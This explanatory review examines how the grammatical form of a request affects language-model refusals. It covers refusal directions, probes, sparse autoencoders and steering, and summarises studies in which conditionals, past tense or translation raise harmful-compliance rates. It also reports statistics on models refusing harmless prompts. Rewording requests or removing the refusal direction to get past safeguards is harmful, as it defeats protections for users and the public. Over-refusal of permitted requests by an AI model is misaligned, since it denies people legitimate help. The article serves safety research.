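# Grammatical Form and Harmful Content in the Refusal Mechanisms of Language Models

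## What refusal, form and content mean inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A user can phrase the same request as an order, a question or a hypothetical, in formal or casual language, and a model may refuse one wording and answer another. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) write that models should decide "according to intent, not presentation". Whether a model does so is partly a question of behaviour, which anyone can observe by rewording requests, and partly a question of mechanism, meaning the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the reply.

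### How training produces refusals

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Base models seldom refuse anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compared saved versions of several model families and found near-zero refusal in the base versions and reliable refusal in the instruction-tuned ones. The tuned versions also refused more harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. Post-training, the comparatively short phase in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, separates the base versions from the tuned ones.

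Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x with the answer y₁ … yₙ, training minimises

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

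Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In safety training, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one contains the harmful material (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. The model itself wrote the refusals, because refusals written by people had made it refuse too often.

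None of these objectives contains a definition of harm. The loss falls when the model refuses the prompts in one group and answers those in the other, so the model can lower it by using any property that distinguishes the groups, whether or not the developers intended it. The training method matters as well as the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models and found that the method changed how the models compute refusal internally.

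### One request in several forms

The content of a request is what the user asks for, and its form is how they word it: the grammatical mood, tense, voice, register and style. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of how grammar affects refusal, describes mood as conveying a sentence's communicative intent, such as a command or a question. It describes tense as placing an event in time, and voice as fixing the relation between an action and its participants. Register is the kind of language used, such as instructional, formal or self-describing.

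| What changes | Wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet: a command | Explain how to prune a rose bush. |
| Mood: a question | How do gardeners prune a rose bush? |
| Mood: a statement | I would like to know how gardeners prune a rose bush. |
| Mood: a hypothetical | If a gardener had a rose bush to prune, what would the steps be? |
| Tense: past | How did gardeners prune a rose bush? |
| Voice: passive | How is a rose bush pruned? |
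| Register: formal | Kindly set out the procedure for pruning a rose bush. |
| Register: self-describing | I am a beginner with one overgrown rose bush and I need to learn to prune it. |

These properties are hard to vary one at a time. The past-tense row differs from the opening command in both mood and tense, so comparing the two does not show which change mattered. Klerings and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion had this problem because it turned commands into past-tense questions. They include a present-tense question to separate the two effects. The past-tense row is also closer to a question about history, so its content is arguably no longer quite the same.

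Grammatical mood also doesn't determine what a speaker is doing. "Can you explain how to prune a rose bush?" has the grammar of a question about ability, but "yes" would not be a full answer. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of an utterance from its grammatical mood and its force (what the speaker does in uttering it).

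### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most research on refusal now relies on. Each layer reads the current vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

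h at layer l + 1 = h at layer l + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and position, a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. h(x) denotes the activation that a prompt x produces at a chosen layer and position.

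Layers communicate only by adding to this vector and reading linear combinations of it, so no single entry need mean anything. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, each a particular mixture of all the entries. Whatever a layer adds along a direction remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

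The position where an activation is measured also matters. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. An activation at one of the markers after the message can draw on the entire request, because attention can bring information forward from every word. Most studies of refusal measure activations there, just before the first word of the reply.

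### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the construction on which most later work builds. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

d = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts), and r = d / ‖d‖.

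The vector d is a difference in means. Each layer and each closing position gives a different candidate, and the researcher keeps the one that controls refusal best on a separate validation set. The two sets of prompts used to compute the means can be small. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts of each kind.

Three formulas follow. The refusal signal of a prompt is the projection of its activation onto r, a single number:

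R(x) = r · h(x).

Removal subtracts the part of an activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − (r · h) r.

Since r has length one, r · h′ = r · h − (r · h)(r · r) = 0, so the signal vanishes and everything at right angles to r stays as it was. Addition pushes the activation along r by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αr,

which raises the signal by exactly α.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the harmful mean be (4, 5) and the harmless mean (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activation (2, 1) has signal R = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Removal changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), whose signal is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Addition with α = 3 instead gives (3.8, 3.4), whose signal is 5. In a real model, researchers usually apply removal at every layer and addition at only one. The strength α has no common scale across models. Joad and colleagues settled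 on 100 for one model and 2.5 for another.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that removing the direction r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), found more than one direction with such effects.

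The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone intervenes on it. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what it represents, which might be refusal, harm, danger or something no one could put into words. The vector also depends on the choice of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas but subtracts the mean for prompts the model did not refuse from the mean for prompts it refused. This differs from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, since models refuse some harmless prompts and answer some harmful ones.

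### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Klerings and colleagues use one that needs almost no fitting. They average each prompt's activations over all token positions, centre them, and compute at each layer the mean of the harmful training prompts, μ_harm, and of the benign ones, μ_benign. A new prompt gets the score

s = cos(h, μ_harm) − cos(h, μ_benign),

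where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They average s over the layers and count the prompt as harmful if the result is zero or more. A probe of this kind becomes a test of wording when its training prompts all have one form and its test prompts have others. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model makes any use of it when it replies.

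Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that one activation carries many properties at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation h as a list of feature strengths and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and each column of W_dec is one feature, a direction in activation space. The list has far more entries than h, but training penalises every nonzero entry, so only a few features are active on any input. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of sentence. Another language model usually labels each feature from examples of text that activate it, and Klerings and colleagues treat these labels only as rough guides.

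Steering means changing activations while the model runs. The usual operation is h′ = h + mv, where h is the activation, v is a direction and m sets the strength; adding the refusal direction is a special case. The direction can be an SAE feature or a difference in means. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compute their directions from pairs of prompts that are identical up to the final answer letter, so that the difference reflects little besides the intended trait. Unlike a probe, steering gives evidence about causes. It needs controls, because a large enough change in almost any direction may make the model refuse a borderline prompt it would otherwise answer. Joad and colleagues compare their results with steering along random vectors and random sets of features.

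### Refusal that depends on content alone

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the requirement that irrelevant changes to a text should not affect a model's prediction. For a predictor f and a text X, Z is a property that should not affect the prediction, and X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else held fixed. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

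For refusal, Z is form. Let D(x) be the probability that the model refuses prompt x; it has to be a probability because models pick their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. A refusal mechanism depends on content alone if, for every pair of prompts x and x′ with the same content,

R(x) = R(x′) and D(x) = D(x′).

Either equality can hold without the other. The activation's component along r may vary a good deal while staying high enough for refusal every time, and form may also affect the decision by a route that does not pass through r. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pursued both kinds of invariance in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One of their methods trains a model to give the same output with and without irrelevant cues in the prompt, and another trains it to have the same residual-stream activations.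 The criterion above is milder than the second method because it constrains only the component along r. A model still has to represent form somewhere to tell a question from a command.

A model's scores can't be expected to match exactly across different wordings of a request, so in practice researchers measure how much they vary. Wu and colleagues subtract the model's score for the most likely answering word from its score for the most likely refusal word, then compute the variance of this difference across several forms of one request. Low variance alone does not show that a model refuses by content, because a model that refused everything would have no variance. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that ought to reverse the outcome. A model that refuses by content should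 make the same decision when only the wording changes, and switch from answering to refusing when the thing requested changes from harmless to harmful.

A model can appear to fail the criterion for three reasons. One is that it does not recognise the harm in some grammatical forms. "Recognise" means only that a probe can tell harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations. If a probe fitted to commands fell to chance on hypotheticals, that would suggest the model represents harm differently in hypotheticals, or not at all, and training would have to improve the recognition itself.

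Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm in every grammatical form, with the form still affecting whether it refuses. In that case, the probe works equally well on commands and hypotheticals, but R and the refusal rate differ between them. Steering can test this directly, because strengthening a purely grammatical feature should then increase refusal even if the prompt's content stays the same.

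The remaining possibility lies with the researcher's instrument. Suppose, as a simplification, that harm adds a vector a to the activation and the command form adds a vector b at right angles to it. If a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones are commands, the difference in means is

d = a + (p − q) b.

With 90% commands among the harmful prompts and 50% among the harmless, d = a + 0.4b. Because this extracted direction includes form, R will be higher for commands than for questions with the same content, even in a model whose later layers do not use b to determine whether to refuse. Matching the two sets of prompts in form makes p and q equal, which removes the b term. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does this with 213 groups of four prompts, closely matched in topic and surface form, but these groups under-represent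 the ambiguous and borderline requests that models also receive.

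## How refusal rates change when only the wording changes

A model that decided by content alone would refuse a harmful request equally often in every wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusal training generalised poorly to past-tense requests. Two studies from August 2026 tested other changes of wording, and at first sight their results conflict. One found a large effect of grammar in every model, while the other found that most rewordings made no significant difference to the average or made the models safer.

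### Eight grammatical forms in sixteen open models

Klerings and colleagues started with JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound suspicious because they touch on the same topics. Every request is a command. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrote each one in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a nominalisation (a noun phrase in place of the verb, as in "the pruning of a rose bush"), three active-voice questions that differ only in tense, and a passive question. When the model produced no usable version in five attempts, sometimes because it refused, the researchers wrote one by hand. They also checked the grammar in samples of every form.

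They gave all eight versions to 16 instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of eight families. Each model responded to each prompt ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A request counted as answered if at least one of the ten replies was both compliant and harmful.

In all 16 models, the conditional produced the highest harmful-compliance rate of any form. Its rate exceeded the command's by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger size did not reliably protect against this effect, since the larger model had the larger increase in three of the eight families.

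Picking the worst of seven forms exaggerates the effect, because the largest of seven noisy differences will usually be above zero even if the forms are all equivalent. Klerings and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, choosing the worst form again each time, and still found the increase in every model. The agreement between models is even stronger evidence, because the conditional would be very unlikely to come out worst 16 times out of 16 if the forms made no difference.

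The table gives counts for single forms, which show how much of the effect comes with mood and how much with tense. The counts are for Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the same researchers used for their experiments on internal features. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token and so produces one fixed reply to each prompt.

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
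|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Question, passive | 10 | 8 |
| Question, present tense | 11 | 16 |
| Question, future tense | 12 | 16 |
| Question, past tense | 17 | 17 |
| Nominalisation | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Rewording 100 requests from commands to present-tense questions changes the mood, and the model answers 11 more of them. Changing only the tense of those questions, from present to past, adds another 6. About two thirds of the total rise of 17 came with the change in mood. The future tense adds one answered request, and the passive voice removes one. A difference of 6 requests in 100 is weak evidence for an effect of tense in this model, but the effect of mood is clear.

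The model refused harmless requests most often when they were phrased as commands or statements, the same forms in which it refused nearly every harmful request (right-hand column). Subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones gives a rough measure of how well the model told the two kinds apart. The difference is 100 − 25 = 75 points for commands and 76 − 8 = 68 for conditionals, and it lies between 66 and 82 in all eight forms. Grammar therefore changed how readily this model refused much more than it changed how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones.

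Phrasing a request as a command does not by itself provoke refusal. Klerings and colleagues tested three models on 60 everyday requests, all phrased as commands, and the models refused at most 1% of them. The same models refused between 10% and 35% of the commands in JBB-Behaviors that sound suspicious but are harmless. Grammar seems to matter mainly when the content already makes refusal likely.

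Safety training aimed at other weaknesses did little to close the gap. "Deep alignment" trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. It reduced the largest increase in Gemma-2 9B from 25 points to 19.

All these rates depend on WildGuard, a language model trained to label replies as refusals or harmful answers. The researchers labelled 120 replies themselves and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.83. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled a reply as a refusal and the human labelled it as compliance, so the published rates of harmful answers are more likely too low than too high. One possible cause is cautious phrasing. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine safety judges, including WildGuard, for errors caused by refusal-like phrases in otherwise harmful replies. Other judges can err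 in the opposite direction. After a joint evaluation exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) reported that its automatic grader often counted a tactful refusal as a failure.

Ten disagreements are too few to show whether WildGuard makes more mistakes on some grammatical forms than on others. Equal error rates would have little effect on the comparison between forms, but if replies to hypotheticals were harder to judge, WildGuard's errors could account for part of the measured difference. An increase of 71 points is too large for such errors to explain, but an increase of 15 points might not be.

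### What ten tries do to a percentage

Counting a request as answered after one success in ten changes the scale of the results. If a model answers a given request with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one answer in k tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model answers a request 1% of the time when it is phrased as a command and 10% of the time when it is phrased as a conditional. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% for the command and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65.1% for the conditional. The difference grows from 9 percentage points on a single try to about 56 over ten. When the chances per try are high, the difference nearly disappears, since 50% and 90% both rise above 99.9% over ten tries.

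The formula can't be used to work backwards from a benchmark average, because some requests are more likely to get an answer than others. If all 100 requests have a 10% chance per try, about 65 of them get an answer within ten tries. If ten requests always get an answer and the other ninety never do, the average per try is still 10%, but only ten requests get an answer within ten tries.

Klerings and colleagues report both measures for Gemma-2 2B. The increase from the command to the worst form is 60 points over ten tries and 24 points with greedy decoding. The extra 36 points come from requests that the model refuses in its single most probable reply but answers in at least one of ten random draws, which happens more often with conditionals than with commands. For the other models, they report only the ten-try increase in full, so the single-try increases could be much smaller than the range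 of 15 to 71 points.

The ten-try measure also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful answers, and does so independently each time, almost 10% of the requests that a model always refuses will count as answered. This would affect both commands and conditionals, so it inflates the two rates more than the difference between them.

Still, repeated tries are useful because a person who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and a single run misses requests that the model answers only occasionally. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, counts a test case as failed if any of k runs ends in an unsafe outcome. Repetition exposed more failures across the range of models, including the stronger ones, so the benchmark reports the repeated-run rate separately from the single-run rate. Averages, however, hardly change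 when researchers repeat a test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, collected replies from 13 models twice. On the 138 prompts common to both rounds, the refusal patterns correlated at 0.975 and differed by about 3 points on average.

The single-try probability is a more direct measure of the mechanism than the ten-try rate. The model computes the same activations from the prompt, and therefore the same refusal signal, on all ten tries. Only the sampling of the reply's words is random. A small difference in the signal between two grammatical forms can therefore produce a large difference in the ten-try rate.

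### Five wordings in five commercial models

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 through their commercial interfaces. They took 370 harmful requests from two public test sets and prepared four further versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. To remove as much randomness as they could, they fixed every version in advance, so that all models received identical text. Each model replied once to each prompt at temperature 0, which suppresses most of the randomness in word choice.

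A Claude model then judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it contained practically useful harmful material. Its judgments about harmful material agreed with a human annotator's on 185 replies, with a kappa of 0.86. Agreement was somewhat lower for Chinese and mixed-language replies (0.82 and 0.81) than for English ones (0.92), but still high enough for the comparison to be usable.

Zhou and colleagues tested four rewordings in each of five models. For each of the 20 tests, they counted the requests whose replies changed from safe to harmful and those whose replies changed from harmful to safe. Six tests were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in five of them the rewording made harmful replies less common. The exception was the Chinese translation in GPT-4o mini, where 24 replies became harmful and 2 became safe, raising the harmful reply rate by 5.9 percentage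 points.

The tests could easily have missed small effects. In a typical test, the outcome changed in either direction for only 26 of the 370 requests. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of the changes went the same way, which here means about 20 against 6, or a net shift of roughly 4 percentage points. The tests would not have missed an effect as large as the 24 points that Klerings and colleagues found in Gemma-2 2B with greedy decoding.

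The averages stayed stable even though results for individual requests changed a good deal. A request that was safe in the standard wording could become unsafe in another, while a different request did the reverse, and the two changes cancelled out in the average. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the five wordings. All figures in the table are percentages.

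| Model | Harmful answers, standard wording | Harmful answers, worst single wording | Harmful answers, any of five wordings | Safe as standard, unsafe in another wording | Harmless prompts answered as standard, refused in another wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
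| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. It gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the requests in the standard wording, and no rewording raised that rate, yet 27.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one wording. On average across the models, testing one randomly chosen wording would have found 53% of the requests that got a harmful answer in any of the five wordings, and testing three would have found 85%.

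Testing a request in five wordings, like trying it ten times, gives it more chances to fail than testing it once, even if wording has no effect. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in their text. Randomness in the replies therefore doesn't explain the changes seen across wordings, at least for these two models. The failures also overlapped across wordings, so some requests are evidently more likely than others to get a harmful answer whatever their form. If the failures had been independent, 26% to 58% of the requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did.

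Some harmless prompts also got an answer in the standard wording but a refusal in at least one other. This happened for between 6% and 18% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to catch over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a related pattern in Llama models, which refused harmless prompts less often as rewording made the prompts less similar to harmful training requests. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, and the repeat-run check covers only the harmful ones. The results therefore show that refusals changed in both directions, but the two ranges can't be compared to determine which change was more common.

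### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different metrics. Klerings and colleagues report the increase for the worst grammatical form over ten random tries, while each of the 20 tests by Zhou and colleagues covers one rewording and one nearly deterministic try. The fairest available comparison is between the 24-point increase for Gemma-2 2B under greedy decoding and the single-form effects in the commercial models, where the largest significant increase was 5.9 points. The gap is considerably smaller without the ten tries, but it remains.

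The two studies also reworded requests in different ways, which probably matters more. Klerings and colleagues varied grammar in English, while three of the four rewordings in the other study changed vocabulary or language. A translated command is normally still a command, so if refusal depends on grammatical mood in particular, those three rewordings should have little effect on average, as the study found. Similarly, in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, changing only the style or language mostly did not change whether two Claude models refused, though changing the tense had more effect.

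Only the indirect question resembles the conditional, and the results for the two forms conflict. Klerings and colleagues found that the conditional was the worst form in all 16 models. But the indirect question lowered the harmful-compliance rate of DeepSeek-V3 from 18.9% to 6.8% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 14.9% to 7.3%. The rate also fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose by 0.8 points for the two GPT models. Some of the indirect questions may have asked for something milder than the originals, since the judge found the intent intact in 82% of them, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings.

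Some of the remaining difference could come from the two definitions of a harmful answer. The Claude judge's definition required material of practical use, while WildGuard's required a reply that was both compliant and harmful. A general discussion in reply to a hypothetical might meet WildGuard's definition but not the Claude judge's, which is stricter.

A model can refuse less often and also give fewer harmful answers. When Zhou and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, and its harmful-compliance rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. About a third of its replies in the Chinese test were neither refusals nor harmful, though the 256-token limit may have cut some of them off before they reached anything useful. Whether the model appears more or less safe in Chinese depends on which of the two rates is measured.

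The remaining possible explanation is that the two studies tested entirely different models. Commercial developers may train on more varied wordings than open-model developers do, but they seldom publish their data. Even in the standard wording, the commercial models gave harmful answers to between 5% and 19% of the requests, so it would be too simple to call them stricter across the board. Running the eight grammatical forms on those five models, with one reply and with ten, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

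The two patterns also suggest different mechanisms. If a conditional makes refusal less likely for most requests and in most models, some general property of conditionals presumably affects the decision to refuse, and researchers can look for it in the activations. When the changes are scattered and cancel out across requests, researchers have no single property to look for. Such changes could occur when a request is so close to the boundary between answering and refusing that almost any rewording moves it across.

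### Frontier models in late 2026

No developer of a late-2026 frontier model appears to have published refusal rates broken down by wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 groups results by topic and by whether the conversation has one turn or several, while its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, divides tests of harmful requests into single-turn harmful, single-turn benign and multi-turn. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card for the November successor under 37 headings, none of which concerns wording.

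OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on difficult conversations modelled on real traffic and sorts the results by category of disallowed content. It reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That may well include resistance to rewording, but an overall result cannot show whether the model resists some grammatical forms less well than others.

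The closest thing to a breakdown by grammatical form is a breakdown by language. *Section 8*, part of a third-party digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of replies to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between seven languages. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that averages can be similar even when different requests fail in each language. The two August studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

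## How researchers read and change grammar inside a model

To study how a grammatical form such as the conditional affects refusal, researchers use tools from research on ordinary syntax. Results are easy to check there because a verb either agrees with its subject or does not. That research shows that a model can represent a grammatical property without using it.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, and picks the label with the highest score. To read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from its activation h, it computes

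p = softmax(Ah + b).

Each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one label, b adds a constant per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b on labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed.

Part of speech belongs to a single word, but much of syntax concerns relations between words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations encode a whole parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. They looked for a matrix B such that, for any two words i and j in a sentence,

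‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between i and j in the tree.

In "The gardener prunes the rose", both nouns depend on "prunes", so two links separate "gardener" from "rose" and four separate the two articles. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt and Manning looked for matrices that transform a model's word vectors so that the distances between them approximate these link counts. They found such matrices for ELMo and BERT, two early language models, but not for the baselines they tested. Joining each word to the word closest to it after the transformation roughly reproduces the tree a linguist would draw.

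A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to label the activation for "walk" as a verb without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

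| Probe for part of speech | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

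*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of this baseline, though not to the need for one. The control task gives each word only one tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that the task therefore rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. For probes that classify whole prompts, researchers can assign the random labels to prompts instead of words, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

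To find out whether later layers use what even a selective probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

Activation patching uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one grammatical property. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The procedure has three steps:

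1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run it on the first sentence again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the second.
3. Check how far the prediction has moved from "is" towards "are".

Let G be the logarithm of p(is)/p(are), averaged over many pairs. It is positive for the first sentence (G₁) and negative for the second (G₂). If G′ is its value after the swap, the component's sufficiency is

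(G₁ − G′) / (G₁ − G₂).

A sufficiency of 100% means swapping the component has the same effect as swapping the noun. To measure necessity, the researchers replace the component's activations with their average over many sentences, which gives a new value G″, and compute (G₁ − G″) / G₁.

Yao and colleagues applied this to pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. They narrowed the circuit for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. On 192 test pairs, G₁ was 3.48 and G₂ was −3.48. Swapping these components brought the value to −2.29, a sufficiency of 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%, and averaging them out brought it to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Ten of the neurons work at the subject, the attention head carries the information to the last word, and the other eight help turn it into a choice of verb. Nearly all of the head's effect passes through one direction. The circuit did almost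 as well on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia (82% and 73%). The researchers chose some of its parts by hand and do not regard it as the model's complete mechanism.

They also tested the model at different points in training. It got 99.0% of pairs right after 2,000 steps and 94.8% at the end, after 143,000, but the attention heads that carried most of the information early in training were different from the one that carried it at the end. A model's mechanism can therefore change while its behaviour stays stable, so a component that matters in one version may not matter in the next.

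Patching can also target a single direction instead of whole components. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, use distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from examples. If h is the activation for the sentence being processed, s is the activation for its counterpart and a is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

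h′ = h + (a · s − a · h) a.

This replaces the component of h along a with the component of s along a and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training adjusts a until the swap changes the model's next word as intended.

The researchers learned such directions in one language and tested them in others, using four models, fifteen languages and three constructions: subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and embedded questions such as "I know what she saw". The directions worked significantly better in other languages than in the controls, especially when the two languages had similar grammars. Because the training selects for directions that change the output, whatever they represent, one control kept the sentences but replaced the verbs with unrelated, ungrammatical words. A direction that merely disturbed the output would have affected those words too.

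### Changing one feature at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate directions without researchers having to specify a property in advance. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of up to 23 languages, then examined which SAE features the probes depended on.

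Patching thousands of features one by one is slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a feature on an output m as

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature between the two inputs).

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once. For each concept and language, the researchers kept the 32 most influential features, and up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers switched off every feature shared by at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

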